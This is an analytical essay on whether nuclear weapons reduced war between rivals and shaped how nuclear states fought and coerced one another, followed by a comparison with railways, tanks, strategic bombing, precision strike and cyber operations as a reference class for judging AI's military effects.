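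A large deterrent effect among rivals is still quite possible. The six rivalries had one war in the combined 309 years since both sides acquired the bomb. If, without nuclear weapons, they had gone to war in 2% of those years, about half their earlier rate, they would have had roughly six. Bell and Miller's result does not exclude such an effect, because finding no significant effect across all pairs of states is weak evidence about the few pairs that were likely to fight. They also allow that nuclear weapons may deter particular kinds of war, such as wars of conquest.

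More data of the same kind would not show that nuclear weapons caused the difference. The five oldest nuclear powers are also the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and have been among the world's strongest states throughout the period. Kroenig and Trager left great-power status out of their model because it overlaps too closely with having nuclear weapons. A regression can't show which of the two prevented war if the same states nearly always have both.

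India and Pakistan are the most useful exception, since neither was a great power when it acquired the bomb and they had already fought each other. They are also the only two countries to have fought a war with each other while both had nuclear weapons. That war, in 1999, stayed small. Finding out whether nuclear weapons kept it small requires evidence of what the two governments considered doing and why they held back, which a statistical model doesn't capture.

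## How have nuclear-armed states fought and made threats since 1945?

In August 1965 Pakistan sent thousands of disguised fighters into Indian-held Kashmir, hoping to start a revolt. India eventually responded by attacking across the international border towards Lahore, and the two countries fought a full-scale war. In 1999 Pakistan tried something similar, sending soldiers posing as militants into the mountains around Kargil. This time India drove them out but ordered its forces not to cross the Line of Control, which divides Kashmir. Both countries had tested nuclear weapons the year before. The bomb did not prevent the war, but it may have changed how India fought, and that change would not show up in a count of wars.

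### Seven conflicts

The table compares three conflicts between nuclear-armed states, two attacks by non-nuclear states on a nuclear-armed state, and two large wars that could have drawn in a second nuclear power. Many of the death tolls are the governments' own figures, which the other side often disputes.

| Conflict | What the attacker wanted | Limits that held | Nuclear signals | Deaths | How the fighting ended |
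|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China and Soviet Union, 1969 | Probably to warn the Soviet Union off the border | Fighting stayed close to the border | Soviet hints of a strike on China's nuclear sites | 58 Soviet and 29 Chinese at Zhenbao Island, by each side's own count | Border talks |
| India and Pakistan, 1999 | Pakistan: heights above an Indian supply road | India stayed on its side of the line; Pakistan kept its air force out | Pakistani warnings | 527 Indian and 453 Pakistani soldiers, by each army's own count | Pakistan withdrew under American pressure |
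| India and Pakistan, May 2025 | India: to punish Pakistan for an attack on tourists | No ground invasion | Pakistan announced a meeting of its nuclear command, then denied it | About 80, by the two governments' own counts | Ceasefire after four days |
| Egypt and Syria against Israel, 1973 | To recover land lost in 1967 | Arab armies fought on occupied land | Reports of an Israeli alert; an American alert | About 2,700 Israeli soldiers; 8,000 to 18,000 Arab soldiers | Ceasefire under superpower pressure |
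| Argentina against Britain, 1982 | To take the Falkland Islands | Britain did not bomb the mainland | None | 255 British and 649 Argentine servicemen, 3 islanders | Argentine surrender |
| Korea, 1950–53 | North Korea: to unify the country | The United States did not bomb Chinese cities or bases | American hints; bombs moved to the Pacific | About 900,000 in battle, on the Correlates of War list | Armistice near the original border |
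| Ukraine, since 2022 | Russia: to control Ukraine, then to annex part of it | NATO sent weapons but no combat forces | Repeated Russian warnings | At least 94,700 in 2025 alone | Still going at the end of 2025 |

### When both sides have the bomb

On 2 March 1969 Chinese troops ambushed a Soviet patrol on Zhenbao, a small island in the Ussuri River that both countries claimed. China had tested its first bomb less than five years earlier and had very few ways to deliver one to Soviet territory. The much larger Soviet arsenal did not stop China from attacking. Soviet forces replied two weeks later with tanks and rocket artillery, but they did not advance into China.

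The Soviet Union then wanted talks, and China refused. In August a Soviet diplomat in Washington asked an American official how the United States would react to an attack on China's nuclear installations. China's leaders took this and similar hints elsewhere seriously enough to leave Beijing in October, and border talks began that month. The threat of nuclear attack probably helped the Soviet Union get those talks, though it did not get the island. Soviet leaders were wary both of nuclear retaliation and of a conventional war against a country of about 800 million people.

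India's restraint in 1999 also had more than one cause. Foreign governments blamed Pakistan for the incursion, and India would have lost some of their support by crossing the Line of Control. Its army chief, V. P. Malik, later said the government could have reconsidered its order not to cross if the campaign in the mountains had failed, so the limit lasted partly because India was winning. Pakistan's generals seem to have expected the bomb to deter a wider Indian attack like the one in 1965. If so, nuclear weapons both encouraged the incursion and helped to limit the response, as the stability-instability paradox predicts.

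India and Pakistan fought under looser limits in May 2025. After gunmen killed 26 people at Pahalgam in Kashmir, India fired missiles at nine sites, some of them in Punjab, Pakistan's most populous province, which it had not struck since the 1971 war. India said it had avoided military bases on the first night, but by the fourth day each country was attacking the other's air bases, including one close to Pakistan's army headquarters. Neither side tried to take territory, and the fighting stopped that evening.

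A short conflict is not necessarily a sign of nuclear restraint. Thailand and Cambodia, which have no nuclear weapons, also agreed to a ceasefire after five days of fighting in July 2025, though they fought again in December. The change in India and Pakistan's aims looks more distinctive. In 1971 India's army invaded East Pakistan and helped to turn it into Bangladesh. Neither country has attempted anything comparable since both acquired nuclear weapons. But India struck deeper into Pakistan in 2025 than in 1999, so any particular limit may not be permanent.

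### Attacking a state that has the bomb

Egypt and Syria attacked Israel on 6 October 1973. Egypt planned to seize a strip of land on the east bank of the Suez Canal and use it to restart diplomacy, not to destroy Israel. That plan fits the theory that Israel's nuclear weapons deterred a bigger attack. The range of Egypt's anti-aircraft missiles could also explain it, because Israeli aircraft could easily attack any troops that advanced beyond the missiles' cover. Syrian forces came closer to Israel's pre-1967 territory than Egyptian forces did, and accounts differ on why Syria's tanks did not go further.

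According to later accounts, Israeli Defence Minister Moshe Dayan suggested preparing a nuclear demonstration in the desperate first days of the 1973 Arab-Israeli war, and Prime Minister Golda Meir refused. Israel's conventional forces recovered soon afterwards, so nobody knows what Meir would have done if they had collapsed.

Argentina's rulers did not think Britain would fight for the Falklands at all, let alone with nuclear weapons. Britain did fight, but without using nuclear weapons. Several British ships had nuclear depth charges on board when the fleet sailed, and the government arranged to keep these weapons out of the combat area. Britain sank the cruiser *General Belgrano* outside the zone it had declared around the islands, killing 323 people, but did not attack air bases on the Argentine mainland.

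Nuclear weapons did not deter Egypt and Syria from attacking Israeli-held territory in 1973, or Argentina from invading the Falkland Islands in 1982. Both attacks were on land outside the nuclear state's recognised home territory. In August 2024, however, Ukraine's army invaded Russia's Kursk region and held part of it for months. Russia responded with conventional forces. Nuclear weapons may still deter attempts to destroy a state that has them, but this is hard to test because few states without nuclear weapons have been strong enough to try.

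### Keeping a second nuclear power out

The Korean War was limited in which states took part and where they fought, but American bombers still destroyed much of North Korea's housing and industry between 1950 and 1953. Chinese and Soviet jets flew from bases in China that American pilots had orders not to bomb. The Soviet pilots wore Chinese uniforms and mostly stayed away from the front line, in case one was captured. American officials knew about them but kept quiet because they feared the public would demand a wider war.

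The Russian military later counted about 300 Soviet servicemen who died in Korea. That is probably enough for the Correlates of War project to list the Soviet Union as a participant, in which case Kargil would no longer be the only war between two nuclear-armed states. Adding Korea to the earlier comparison of six rivalries gives two wars in the combined 309 years after both rivals had the bomb, or about 0.6% a year, still well below the 3.8% for the years before.

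It is less clear that nuclear weapons imposed the limits in Korea. The Soviet Union had only a handful of bombs and no good way to deliver them to the United States. American leaders mainly feared a third world war that would begin in Europe while their army was in Asia. Mueller's argument, that the prospect of another conventional world war was frightening enough, explains Korea better than it explains the later Cold War. American officials later claimed that nuclear threats had persuaded China to accept the armistice of 1953, but it is doubtful that those threats reached Beijing clearly. Stalin's death that March is at least as good an explanation.

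Russia's warnings over Ukraine were much more public. On the first day of the invasion, Vladimir Putin warned that anyone who interfered would face consequences they had never seen in their history. NATO governments refused to send troops or enforce a no-fly zone, and many gave the danger of nuclear war as a reason. But they did send artillery, then tanks, long-range missiles and fighter aircraft, including several types they had at first considered too provocative. Russia did not bomb the depots in Poland that the weapons passed through. Each side's arsenal apparently discouraged the other from attacking it directly, but did not prevent NATO governments from giving Ukraine a very large amount of military aid.

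In its 2022 review of nuclear policy, the Pentagon said that Russia was using its arsenal as a "shield" for conventional aggression. Suh, in *Revisiting the Emboldening Power of Nuclear Weapons*, uses his statistical findings to question whether nuclear weapons generally embolden states, and suggests that personalist leaders such as Putin may accept more risk. Both could be right about Ukraine. Putin might have invaded even without nuclear weapons, but NATO would then have had less reason to stay out.

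The war in Ukraine has been large even though NATO's forces were kept out. Uppsala University's death toll for 2025 alone is about a hundred times that of the entire Falklands War.

### Do nuclear states get their way?

Deterrence means threatening an opponent to keep it from doing something, while compellence, a term from Schelling, means threatening it to make it do something. A state that holds a territory can deter an invader by promising to defend it, but a state that wants the territory has to compel the owner to leave. Compellence is generally harder, and the Soviet threats of 1969 suggest why, since China eventually agreed to talk but did not give up Zhenbao.

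Sechser and Fuhrmann (2013), in *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail*, argued that nuclear weapons are especially poor tools for compellence. They cannot seize a city or rescue hostages, and using them might destroy the thing in dispute. Using them would also provoke an enormous backlash, and the state making the demand rarely has its survival at stake.

They tested this with data on 210 threats between 1918 and 2001. In each, at least one state demanded a material change and threatened force if the target did not comply. The data exclude demands between states already at war. Because some threats came from several states together, there are 242 pairs of challenger and target. The challenger had nuclear weapons in 49 of these pairs. They counted a threat as successful only if the target met every demand and the challenger did not have to use force. *Standoffs*, a chapter of their 2017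 book, gives the results.

| Challenger | Threats that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Has nuclear weapons | 20% |
| Has no nuclear weapons | 32% |
| Has nuclear weapons, and the target has none | 16% |
| All other cases | 33% |

With controls for conventional power, past conflict, the stakes and displays of force, the predicted success rate is 29% for threats by nuclear states and 41% for threats by other states, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The conclusion is the same when the analysis uses the number of warheads instead of simple possession, leaves out the years before 1945, or counts cases with partial compliance or small amounts of force as successes.

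Nuclear states barely take more risks than other states, although Schelling's theory of brinkmanship suggests that they might do better if they did. Nuclear challengers mobilized or displayed their forces in 78% of cases, compared with 74% for nonnuclear challengers.

Some of the failures are surprising. American threats did not free the crew of the USS *Pueblo* from North Korea in 1968 or the embassy hostages from Iran in 1979, although releasing the prisoners would have harmed neither government's security much. British threats did not get Argentina out of the Falklands. But some failures come from the same episode. The demand that Iraq leave Kuwait in 1990 is counted once for Britain and once for the United States, and the demand that Serbia stop ethnic cleansing in Kosovo is counted three times. Sechser and Fuhrmann report that their results are largely unchanged when they keep only the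 main challenger in each case.

### Why the data on crises give a different answer

*Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve* (Kroenig, 2013), published in the same journal issue, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. It examined 20 crises in which both sides had nuclear weapons and found that the state with the larger arsenal was more likely to win. That state won about half the time, while the state with the smaller arsenal won about one time in six. The rest had no clear winner. The paper reports 52 observations, but these are 26 pairs of opponents, each counted twice, once from each side.

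Kroenig explains this through brinkmanship. In the earlier example, a state that would lose $1,000 in an all-out war could accept a risk of about 2% to gain $20. If its opponent has a smaller arsenal and would lose $2,000, the opponent can accept only about 1%. The state with the larger arsenal can therefore hold out longer. Charles Glaser, introducing an H-Diplo/ISSF roundtable on Kroenig's later book, objects that this does not overcome the older case against superiority when both sides face destruction. If losing half its cities would already ruin a country, the prospect of losing the other half would make it little more cautious.

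Beardsley and Asal's earlier *Winning with the Bomb* (2009) found that nuclear states were more likely to prevail in crises against states without nuclear weapons, and that those crises were shorter. The advantage weakened or disappeared when both sides had the bomb. The study used the same collection of international crises, from 1945 to 2000, and included 79 pairs of opponents in which at least one state had nuclear weapons. In *Nuclear weapons as shields* (2009), Beardsley and Asal found that states were more reluctant to use violence against nuclear-armed opponents, but that nuclear weapons had little effect on how often crises occurred.

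The studies disagree partly because they count different things. According to *Standoffs*, about 85% of the observations in the crisis data contain no coercive threat. In 1964, for example, Belgian paratroopers flew to the Congo in American aircraft to rescue hostages. The Soviet Union denounced the operation, and the crisis data count it as an American victory over the Soviet Union, although neither had threatened the other. The crisis data also count military victories as successes, including the American-led coalition's victory in the 1991 Gulf War. Sechser and Fuhrmann's data count the same case as a failure, because Iraq ignored the ultimatum and the coalition had to fight.

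Kroenig's finding also rests on very few contests. If the United States wins a crisis, the Soviet Union can't also win it, so the two observations of each contest are not independent. In *Survivability not Superiority*, Higgins, Huff and Strezhnev (2013) checked the statistics before questioning any historical judgements, and found that an error in a variable had grouped the 26 contests into only 17. Correcting it raised the p-value for superiority from 0.003 to 0.039, and a better adjustment for small samples raised it to 0.072, above the usual threshold of 0.05.

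Critics have questioned several of the cases in Kroenig's data. He includes France in the Berlin crisis of 1961, when it had tested a bomb but had no arsenal. He also counts India as having nuclear superiority over Pakistan at Kargil, although American officials later doubted that it did. In the revised analysis, a secure second-strike capability predicted victory better than a larger arsenal did, but the critics warn against trusting any firm conclusion from so few cases.

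Kroenig criticized Sechser and Fuhrmann's data in a reply on the Duck of Minerva, a political science blog. Some of their models imply that states do better at compellence when they are weaker, in conventional as well as nuclear forces. Kroenig called this result bizarre and suspected a problem in how they had classified the cases.

A less damaging explanation is that strong states may make larger demands. In a version of Fearon's example, suppose one state makes a single demand for part of the $100, and the other either accepts or fights. War costs the first state $20. It costs the second between $0 and $40, with every amount equally likely, and only the second state knows how much. If the first state has an even chance of winning a war, its best demand is $60, which the other accepts 75% of the time. If its chance of winning is 80%, its best demand is $90, and the other still accepts 75%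 of the time. The stronger state gets $30 more from each successful threat, but its threats don't succeed more often.

Sechser and Fuhrmann checked for this sort of bias. They found that nuclear challengers were less likely than others to make demands about territory or leadership (51% against 72%), and their results did not change when they modeled which threats states choose to make. But two demands about territory can differ greatly in how much the challenger wants. In the H-Diplo/ISSF *Roundtable XI-15* on their book, Beardsley raised the familiar objection that states do not acquire the bomb at random, and added that the choice of which state to count as the challenger could be arbitrary. In the Cuban crisis, the United States demanded that the Soviet Union remove its missiles, but the Soviet Union had started the crisis by putting them there.

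### Threats that were actually nuclear

Most threats by nuclear states do not involve nuclear weapons. For example, nobody thought the United States might use them on Serbia in 1999. *Revisiting the Effectiveness of Nuclear Compellent Threats* (Downes and Glaser 2026) therefore studies only threats to use nuclear weapons. The paper's draft, *Compelling with the Bomb* (2024), found just ten such threats since 1945, in nine cases, and counted three of them as plausible successes: the threat to Japan in 1945, the threat over Cuba in 1962, and the second Soviet threat to China in 1969. Under Sechser and Fuhrmann's strict rule, that Soviet threat counts as a failure because China complied only after some fighting.

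Three successes out of ten is about the same as the rate for non-nuclear challengers, but with so few cases the true rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. Downes and Glaser also explain why the size of the arsenals may not predict who wins. A government that expects a nuclear threat, and knows it would give in, will usually stay out of the crisis. The governments that do enter one usually care enough to resist, so the outcome depends on what each side learns about the other during the crisis. If the threat comes as a surprise, as it did to Japan, the target had no chance to stay out, and a large nuclear advantage should matter more.

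*How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (2019) argues that no single model fits every crisis. The danger of losing control may decide one crisis, while in another that danger is low enough for the side with the stronger conventional army to prevail. A study that averages across both kinds could find almost any effect. *Why Strategic Superiority Still Doesn't Matter* (Ruiz and Preble, 2026) argues more confidently that a larger arsenal does not help, citing American leaders' judgement during the Cuban missile crisis.

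On balance, Sechser and Fuhrmann's data are better suited to the question, because they consist of actual demands. They are good evidence that having the bomb does not reliably make opponents obey, but much weaker evidence that it gives no leverage at all. Nuclear states probably get some concessions without threatening anyone, and their opponents may avoid challenging them in the first place.

### Why has nobody used nuclear weapons since 1945?

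Fear of retaliation is an obvious reason why the United States and the Soviet Union never used nuclear weapons on each other. It does not explain Britain's restraint in the Falklands well, since Argentina had no bomb and no nuclear-armed ally likely to avenge it. The United States also lost in Vietnam, and the Soviet Union in Afghanistan, without using nuclear weapons.

The political scientist Nina Tannenwald attributes this restraint to a nuclear taboo, a shared belief that using these weapons first is illegitimate. In a 1999 article she compared the American decision to bomb Japan with decisions not to use the bomb in Korea, Vietnam and the 1991 Gulf War. She argued that the anti-nuclear movement and governments without the bomb had helped moral and political objections grow.

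A taboo can constrain leaders who do not share it. In March 1953 President Eisenhower and his Secretary of State, John Foster Dulles, agreed at a National Security Council meeting that the taboo on atomic weapons would somehow have to be destroyed. They evidently saw it as an obstacle, which supports Tannenwald's claim that the norm had political force, but not the stronger idea that decent people found nuclear use unthinkable. Joshua Schwartz, who defines the taboo in that stronger way, thinks it is a myth, because American and other officials have seriously considered using the bomb several times.

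Survey experiments can test whether people are reluctant to use nuclear weapons even when they don't fear retaliation. In one, published in 2013, Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino asked Americans how to destroy a laboratory in Syria where terrorists were building a nuclear bomb. When nuclear and conventional missiles were equally likely to work, only about a fifth preferred the nuclear ones. When the nuclear missiles had a 90% chance of success and the conventional ones 45%, about half did. Some people were therefore reluctant for reasons other than retaliation, but for many that reluctance disappeared when nuclear missiles were more likely to work.

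Sagan and Valentino later asked survey participants to imagine a war with Iran in which an invasion would kill 20,000 American soldiers. More than half preferred to force a surrender by dropping a nuclear bomb on an Iranian city, even though it would kill 100,000 civilians. With Janina Dill, they also surveyed people in Britain, France and Israel. Majorities said they would support using nuclear weapons if that was the most effective option, but support fell when many civilians would die.

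In these answers, people seem to be weighing consequences more than obeying a taboo. The answers are not direct evidence about leaders, who know more about nuclear weapons, have to consider allies, and would be responsible for the result. But they suggest that public disgust would not reliably stop a president who wanted to use the bomb.

A third explanation is that nuclear weapons have rarely been worth using. Conventional weapons can destroy most military targets, and a nuclear attack might frighten neutral countries into building bombs of their own. This would explain why Britain did not use nuclear weapons in 1982, even if it had no moral objection to them. It could also explain why Russia gave up the city of Kherson in November 2022, weeks after claiming to have annexed it, rather than use nuclear weapons against an opponent that had none. The United States had warned Russia of severe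 consequences, and China had publicly opposed nuclear use, so the effects of norms and practical disadvantages are difficult to separate in that case too.

The norm against nuclear use seems real but probably not absolute. It adds to the drawbacks of using nuclear weapons, and so far the military benefits have seldom looked large enough to outweigh them. A decisive test would need a nuclear state that faced destruction by an invader and still held back. There has been no such case, and Israel recovered too quickly in 1973 to provide one.

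### Which limits are new?

Limited war is much older than the bomb. Eighteenth-century governments often fought for a province or a fortress, and a weak army can have limited aims because it can't achieve more. But since 1945, some of the strongest states have kept their direct fighting with each other to border areas, secret air combat or a few days of strikes, which is unusual for states with bitter disputes and the means to fight major wars. No nuclear-armed state has tried to conquer another. The change is clearest for India and Pakistan, because they fought larger wars with each other before they had the bomb.

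Wars in which only one side has nuclear weapons show little sign of a similar change. The United States bombed North Korea and Vietnam very heavily, and Russia has fought a long war of conquest in Ukraine. States without the bomb have continued to resist nuclear powers and have sometimes attacked them. The main difference is that other nuclear powers usually avoid fighting openly and send weapons, money or disguised pilots instead. That lowers the risk of a war between nuclear powers but can help the fighting continue for years.

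## How often have other military technologies changed war?

Nuclear weapons have probably made war rarer between a few pairs of rivals, and those rivals have fought each other under tight limits. But nuclear weapons are only one technology, and predicting the effects of another, such as AI, requires a larger reference class. It should include inventions that armies expected to be decisive but that disappointed them.

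### Seven technologies, two tests

A technology passes the frequency test if the states that had it went to war with other states noticeably more or less often after getting it, the change lasted, and no other explanation fits as well. It passes the conduct test if major armed forces had to give up a standard way of fighting because of it, or reorganised to use it.

| Technology | Did states go to war more or less often? | Did it change how they fought? |
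|---|---|---|
| Railways, from the 1840s | No clear change | Yes: trains assembled and supplied much larger armies |
| Rifled small arms and machine guns, from the 1850s | No clear change | Yes: massed attacks across open ground became suicidal |
| Tanks, from 1916 | No clear change | Yes: armoured divisions could exploit a breakthrough |
| Strategic bombing, from 1915 | No clear change | Yes: cities and factories far from the front became targets |
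| Nuclear weapons, from 1945 | Probably less often, between rivals that both had them | Yes: those rivals kept their direct fighting small |
| Precision strike, from the 1970s | No clear change | Yes: one guided bomb could do the work of many unguided ones |
| Cyber operations, from about 2007 | No clear change | Not much: hacking has mostly supported spying, sabotage and ordinary fighting |

A finding of "no clear change" is weak evidence that a technology had no effect, because wars are rare enough that it could halve their number without anyone being able to prove it.

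Railways show how a short record can mislead. *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648* (Fearon, 1997) uses a list on which the great powers fought each other only four times between 1815 and 1913, in the Crimean War and in three wars over the unification of Italy and Germany. All four began between 1853 and 1870, while railways were spreading across Europe. An observer in 1871 could have concluded that railways caused war. The networks then kept growing through 43 years without a war between European great powers, and an observer in 1913 could have concluded the opposite.

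The effect of precision strike is similarly hard to isolate. The United States went to war with Iraq, Serbia, Afghanistan and Iraq again between 1991 and 2003, and guided weapons made those wars cheaper for it. But the collapse of the Soviet Union in the same period also removed the one state that could have stood in its way.

Cyber operations are the only technology in the table to fail both tests. On the day Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Russian hackers disabled thousands of satellite modems, including some that Ukraine's forces relied on, but the course of the war soon depended on artillery, trenches and drones. An essay from the Hoover Institution suggests that cyber weapons might still affect the chance of war. Unlike a missile, a cyber weapon usually stops working once the target knows about it, so governments hide what they have and can't judge one another's strength. In the bargaining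 model, this kind of private information can prevent a settlement, but the essay has no data to show that secrecy about cyber weapons has ever done so.

### When attacking is easier than defending

Offence-defence theory is the best-known attempt to explain which technologies should cause war. Jervis argued in 1978 that when attacking is easier than defending, even governments that only want to be safe have reason to arm heavily and strike early. Van Evera, in *Offense, Defense, and the Causes of War*, lists ten ways that easy conquest leads to war, for example by making governments negotiate less, keep more secrets and present their rivals with faits accomplis. On this theory, railways and tanks should make war more likely because they help armies advance, while machine guns and nuclear weapons, which let defenders punish attackers, should make it less likely.

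Fearon compared this prediction with the record since 1648 and found almost the reverse. Between 1648 and 1789, improved fortresses made invasion slow and expensive. An army that bypassed a fortress exposed its supply lines, and one that stopped to besiege it could lose the whole campaigning season. The median war involving a great power lasted four years. After Napoleon, armies moved much faster, single battles often settled wars, and the median fell to less than ten months. Yet the great powers fought each other about 14 times per century in the earlier period (20 times in all) and only four times per century between 1815 and 1913.

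He suggests that decisive wars frighten rulers. In the $100 example, suppose a leader's satisfaction rises with the square root of the state's share, so that losing a few dollars hurts more than gaining a few helps. If war brings total victory or total defeat with equal chances, the leader will accept any settlement of at least $25. If an even split is a third, equally likely result, war is less risky and the leader will accept no less than about $32. The range of shares on which two such leaders can agree therefore narrows from $25–$75 to about $32–$68.

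Rulers had more to fear from war after Napoleon. Between 1648 and the French Revolution, no great-power monarch lost the throne because of a war. Fearon cites a study of 1815 to 1975 in which 44% of the regimes that started a war and lost it fell violently during the war or within three years. Great powers also seem to have become more selective about when to attack. The side that started a war won slightly more than half the time before 1800 and 74% of the time in the nineteenth century.

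Fearon attributes part of the decline to politics, because the French Revolution forced rulers to justify their wars to the public. The mass army was also more a social invention than a weapon. So his comparison doesn't prove that easier attack prevents war, but it is a serious problem for the theory that easier attack makes war more likely. The evidence on distance fits that theory better. Distance makes attack harder, and of the 67 interstate wars since 1815 on the list he used, 59 were between neighbours or states separated by less than 150 miles of water, though neighbours also have more to quarrel about.

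Larger statistical tests have produced conflicting results. Adams, in *Attack and Conquer?*, looked at great powers and nuclear states from 1800 to 1997 and found that technology was a significant predictor of both attack and conquest. *Offense-defense theory* used worldwide counts of wars and disputes, and its results cast doubt on offense-defense theory. Both could be right if the effect is limited to the strongest states. An offensive advantage also may not always leave states worse off. In the model in *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, states do best when defence is strong, but they do worse at a middling balance than when attack is so easy that war is likely.

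### Lieber's case for politics

Keir Lieber, who later co-wrote *The Myth of the Nuclear Revolution*, challenged offence-defence theory in *War and the Engineers* (2005). He examined two technologies that should favour attackers (railways and tanks) and two that should favour defenders (the late-nineteenth-century improvements in small arms and artillery, and nuclear weapons). He asked whether each had the expected effect on the battlefield and whether it affected decisions about war. According to Pavelec's 2009 review, he argues effectively that neither kind of technology pushed states into war or kept them out of it. Lieber's earlier *Grasping the Technological Peace* (2000) had concluded from the same four cases that technology occasionally favours one side, but that beliefs about this have little effect on the likelihood of war.

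Railways can carry reserves to a threatened border as easily as they carry an invasion force, and soldiers can learn to survive heavier fire. Lieber therefore thinks that governments fight when the balance of power offers them something to gain, and use whatever technology they have. His argument about nuclear weapons is stronger for rivalry than for war, since he accepts in his later book that they make a major war between their owners less likely.

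In his review of *War and the Engineers*, Damon Coletta objects that Lieber, unlike Van Evera, separates equipment from doctrine and organisation. Lieber defends this separation by arguing that equipment is easier to measure and that strong armies soon find the best way to use it. Coletta doubts the second point because Germany spent years between the world wars experimenting and reorganising before its tanks defeated France in 1940.

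Fearon distinguishes between a change in the balance of power and a change in whether weapons favour attack or defence. Tanks helped Germany in 1940 because Germany used them better than its enemies did, which changed the balance of power. By the 1970s both sides in central Europe had thousands of tanks, and analysts generally thought the defender had the advantage. The tank itself may have favoured neither attack nor defence. But a state that learns to use a weapon before its rivals do will not keep that lead for long, so it has a reason to attack soon. Lieber's method largely excludes this effect.

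The First World War is the theory's standard example. Van Evera (1984), in *The Cult of the Offensive*, argued that European armies and publics had convinced themselves that attacks would be quick and decisive, and that this belief was a principal cause of the war. Lieber, in *The New History of World War I*, replied that German leaders knew the war would almost certainly be long and bloody but started it anyway because they wanted to dominate Europe. Jack Snyder, who had written a book on the offensive doctrines of 1914, replied to Lieber in *Defensive Realism and the "New" History of World War I* (2008). If Lieber is right, the theory loses its best example. Even if he is wrong, Europe's great powers had believed in the offensive for more than twenty years without fighting one another, so the belief can't have been enough to cause the war.

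### Do better weapons win battles?

Stephen Biddle argues in *Military Power* (2004) that who wins a war depends more on force employment, meaning the doctrine and tactics with which an army uses its weapons, than on technology. By 1918 the best armies had learned to survive modern firepower by spreading out, using cover, moving in small groups while others fired to keep the enemy's heads down, and holding reserves well behind the front. Biddle calls this the modern system. As enemy weapons improved, armies that had mastered it could still survive, while those that had not became more vulnerable.

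Biddle tested his argument with three battles, statistics and a computer simulation. The Ashbrook Center's *Transformation*, a favourable review, notes that the battles seem to suit rival theories better than his own. In March 1918 the Germans broke through on the Somme with hardly any tanks, the first such success on the Western Front in years. In July 1944 the British attacked in Normandy with more than a thousand tanks and enormous air support, but failed to break out. Biddle thinks American weapons, which seem to explain the victory in the Gulf War of 1991, were so effective because the Iraqis had prepared their positions badly and left themselves exposed.

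The most serious difficulty is that force employment and technology can't be ranked if the effect of each depends on the other. Suppose an old weapon destroys 10% of an exposed army and 5% of a well-hidden one, and a new weapon destroys 80% and 6%. The new weapon matters a great deal against exposed armies but hardly at all against well-hidden ones, so a study's conclusion will depend on which armies it examines. In 1991 the coalition's loss rate was less than a tenth of what earlier mechanised attackers had suffered. Armies had fought badly before without such a lopsided result, so the new weapons must have contributed, and Biddle agrees that the result required both the weapons and the poor fighting. *Military Power* (2005), another review, attributes to him a more cautious claim that is easier to defend, that force employment plays as big a role as numbers or technology.

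The Hoover Institution essay also cites a comparison from the military historian Trevor Dupuy. Napoleon's army advanced on Moscow at about 14 kilometres a day in 1812, and Hitler's at about 10 in 1941, despite its tanks and lorries. The comparison is hardly fair, because the Russians mostly retreated in front of Napoleon and mostly fought Hitler. Still, it illustrates that armies with new machines often achieve less than the machines seem to allow because the enemy has new machines too.

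### The bomber will always get through

Between the world wars, the Italian general Giulio Douhet and the American officer Billy Mitchell predicted that bombing would quickly terrorise a population into surrender. Stanley Baldwin told the British Parliament in 1932 that "the bomber will always get through". British officials worked out from German raids in the First World War that each ton of bombs would kill or injure about 50 people, and multiplied this by the tonnage they thought Germany could drop. By 1937 they expected 600,000 deaths in the first 60 days of bombing.

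That forecast implied 10,000 deaths a day. During the eight months of the Blitz, the average was below 200, and German air attacks killed about 60,000 civilians in Britain in the whole war. The planners had extrapolated from a handful of raids and assumed that Germany would concentrate on destroying London from the first day. They could not have known in the early 1930s how much radar would help the defenders. The prediction about morale was also wrong. Allied bombing killed several hundred thousand German civilians, and Germany kept fighting until foreign armies had occupied most of it.

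The fear of bombing probably made Britain and France more cautious when Hitler threatened Czechoslovakia in 1938, although historians disagree about how much. Both still declared war on Germany a year later. When Brodie argued in 1946 that one raid could now destroy a city, he was in effect claiming that the atomic bomb had made Douhet's prediction true. The prediction's earlier failure was a good reason to doubt him, but his arithmetic about bombers and air defences explained why the result would be different.

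Exaggerated hopes for new technology are also dangerous. Brookings' *Artificial intelligence, international security, and the risk of war* warns that aggressors often expect it to bring a quick victory, and cites Germany in 1914 and 1941, the United States in Vietnam and Iraq, and possibly Russia in 2022. This is plausible, but the examples are all wars, and we can't tell how often such optimism leads to war without also counting the cases in which a government believed in its new weapons and stayed at peace. Lieber's account of 1914, if correct, would also rule out the first example.

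### The revolution in military affairs

The Gulf War revived the hope of quick victory with few losses. Ground combat lasted about 100 hours, and American planners spoke of linking sensors and guided weapons into a system that could find and destroy targets almost anywhere. Soviet theorists had predicted something like this years earlier. In the United States the idea became known as a revolution in military affairs, and it underlies the debate over war's nature and character.

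CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, defines a military revolution as a combination of new operations and organisation, often driven by technology, that makes earlier ways of fighting obsolete. Andrew Marshall, the Pentagon official most associated with the idea, insisted that technology only made a revolution possible, and that armies also had to change their methods and often their structure. Germany did this when it put its tanks into separate formations instead of tying them to the infantry. CSET's other example, the American navy's use of aircraft carriers, is less convincing, because Japan had massed six carriers against Pearl Harbor before the United States did anything similar.

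Marshall's definition is sensible, but it makes the theory hard to refute. If a new weapon changes little, the theory's supporters can always say that the army has not yet reorganised properly.

The strategist Colin Gray raised more practical doubts in 1996. He expected opponents to adapt, rivals to copy commercial technology quickly, and armies that depended on information to become vulnerable when they lost it. He also thought it odd to prepare for a better version of the Gulf War when many observers expected guerrilla wars. Wirtz (2025), in *Colin Gray, the RMA, and the Rise of Drone Warfare*, finds that these doubts held up well. The United States could destroy almost any target it could identify in Iraq and Afghanistan, but this was of limited use against ideologically motivated opponents who were hard to find.

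Even if Gray is right, precision strike clearly changed how the United States fought, so it passes the conduct test. Fewer than a tenth of the bombs and missiles that American aircraft used in 1991 were guided, compared with about two-thirds in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Precision strike had much less effect on whether the United States achieved its war aims.

### Does a technical jump predict a political one?

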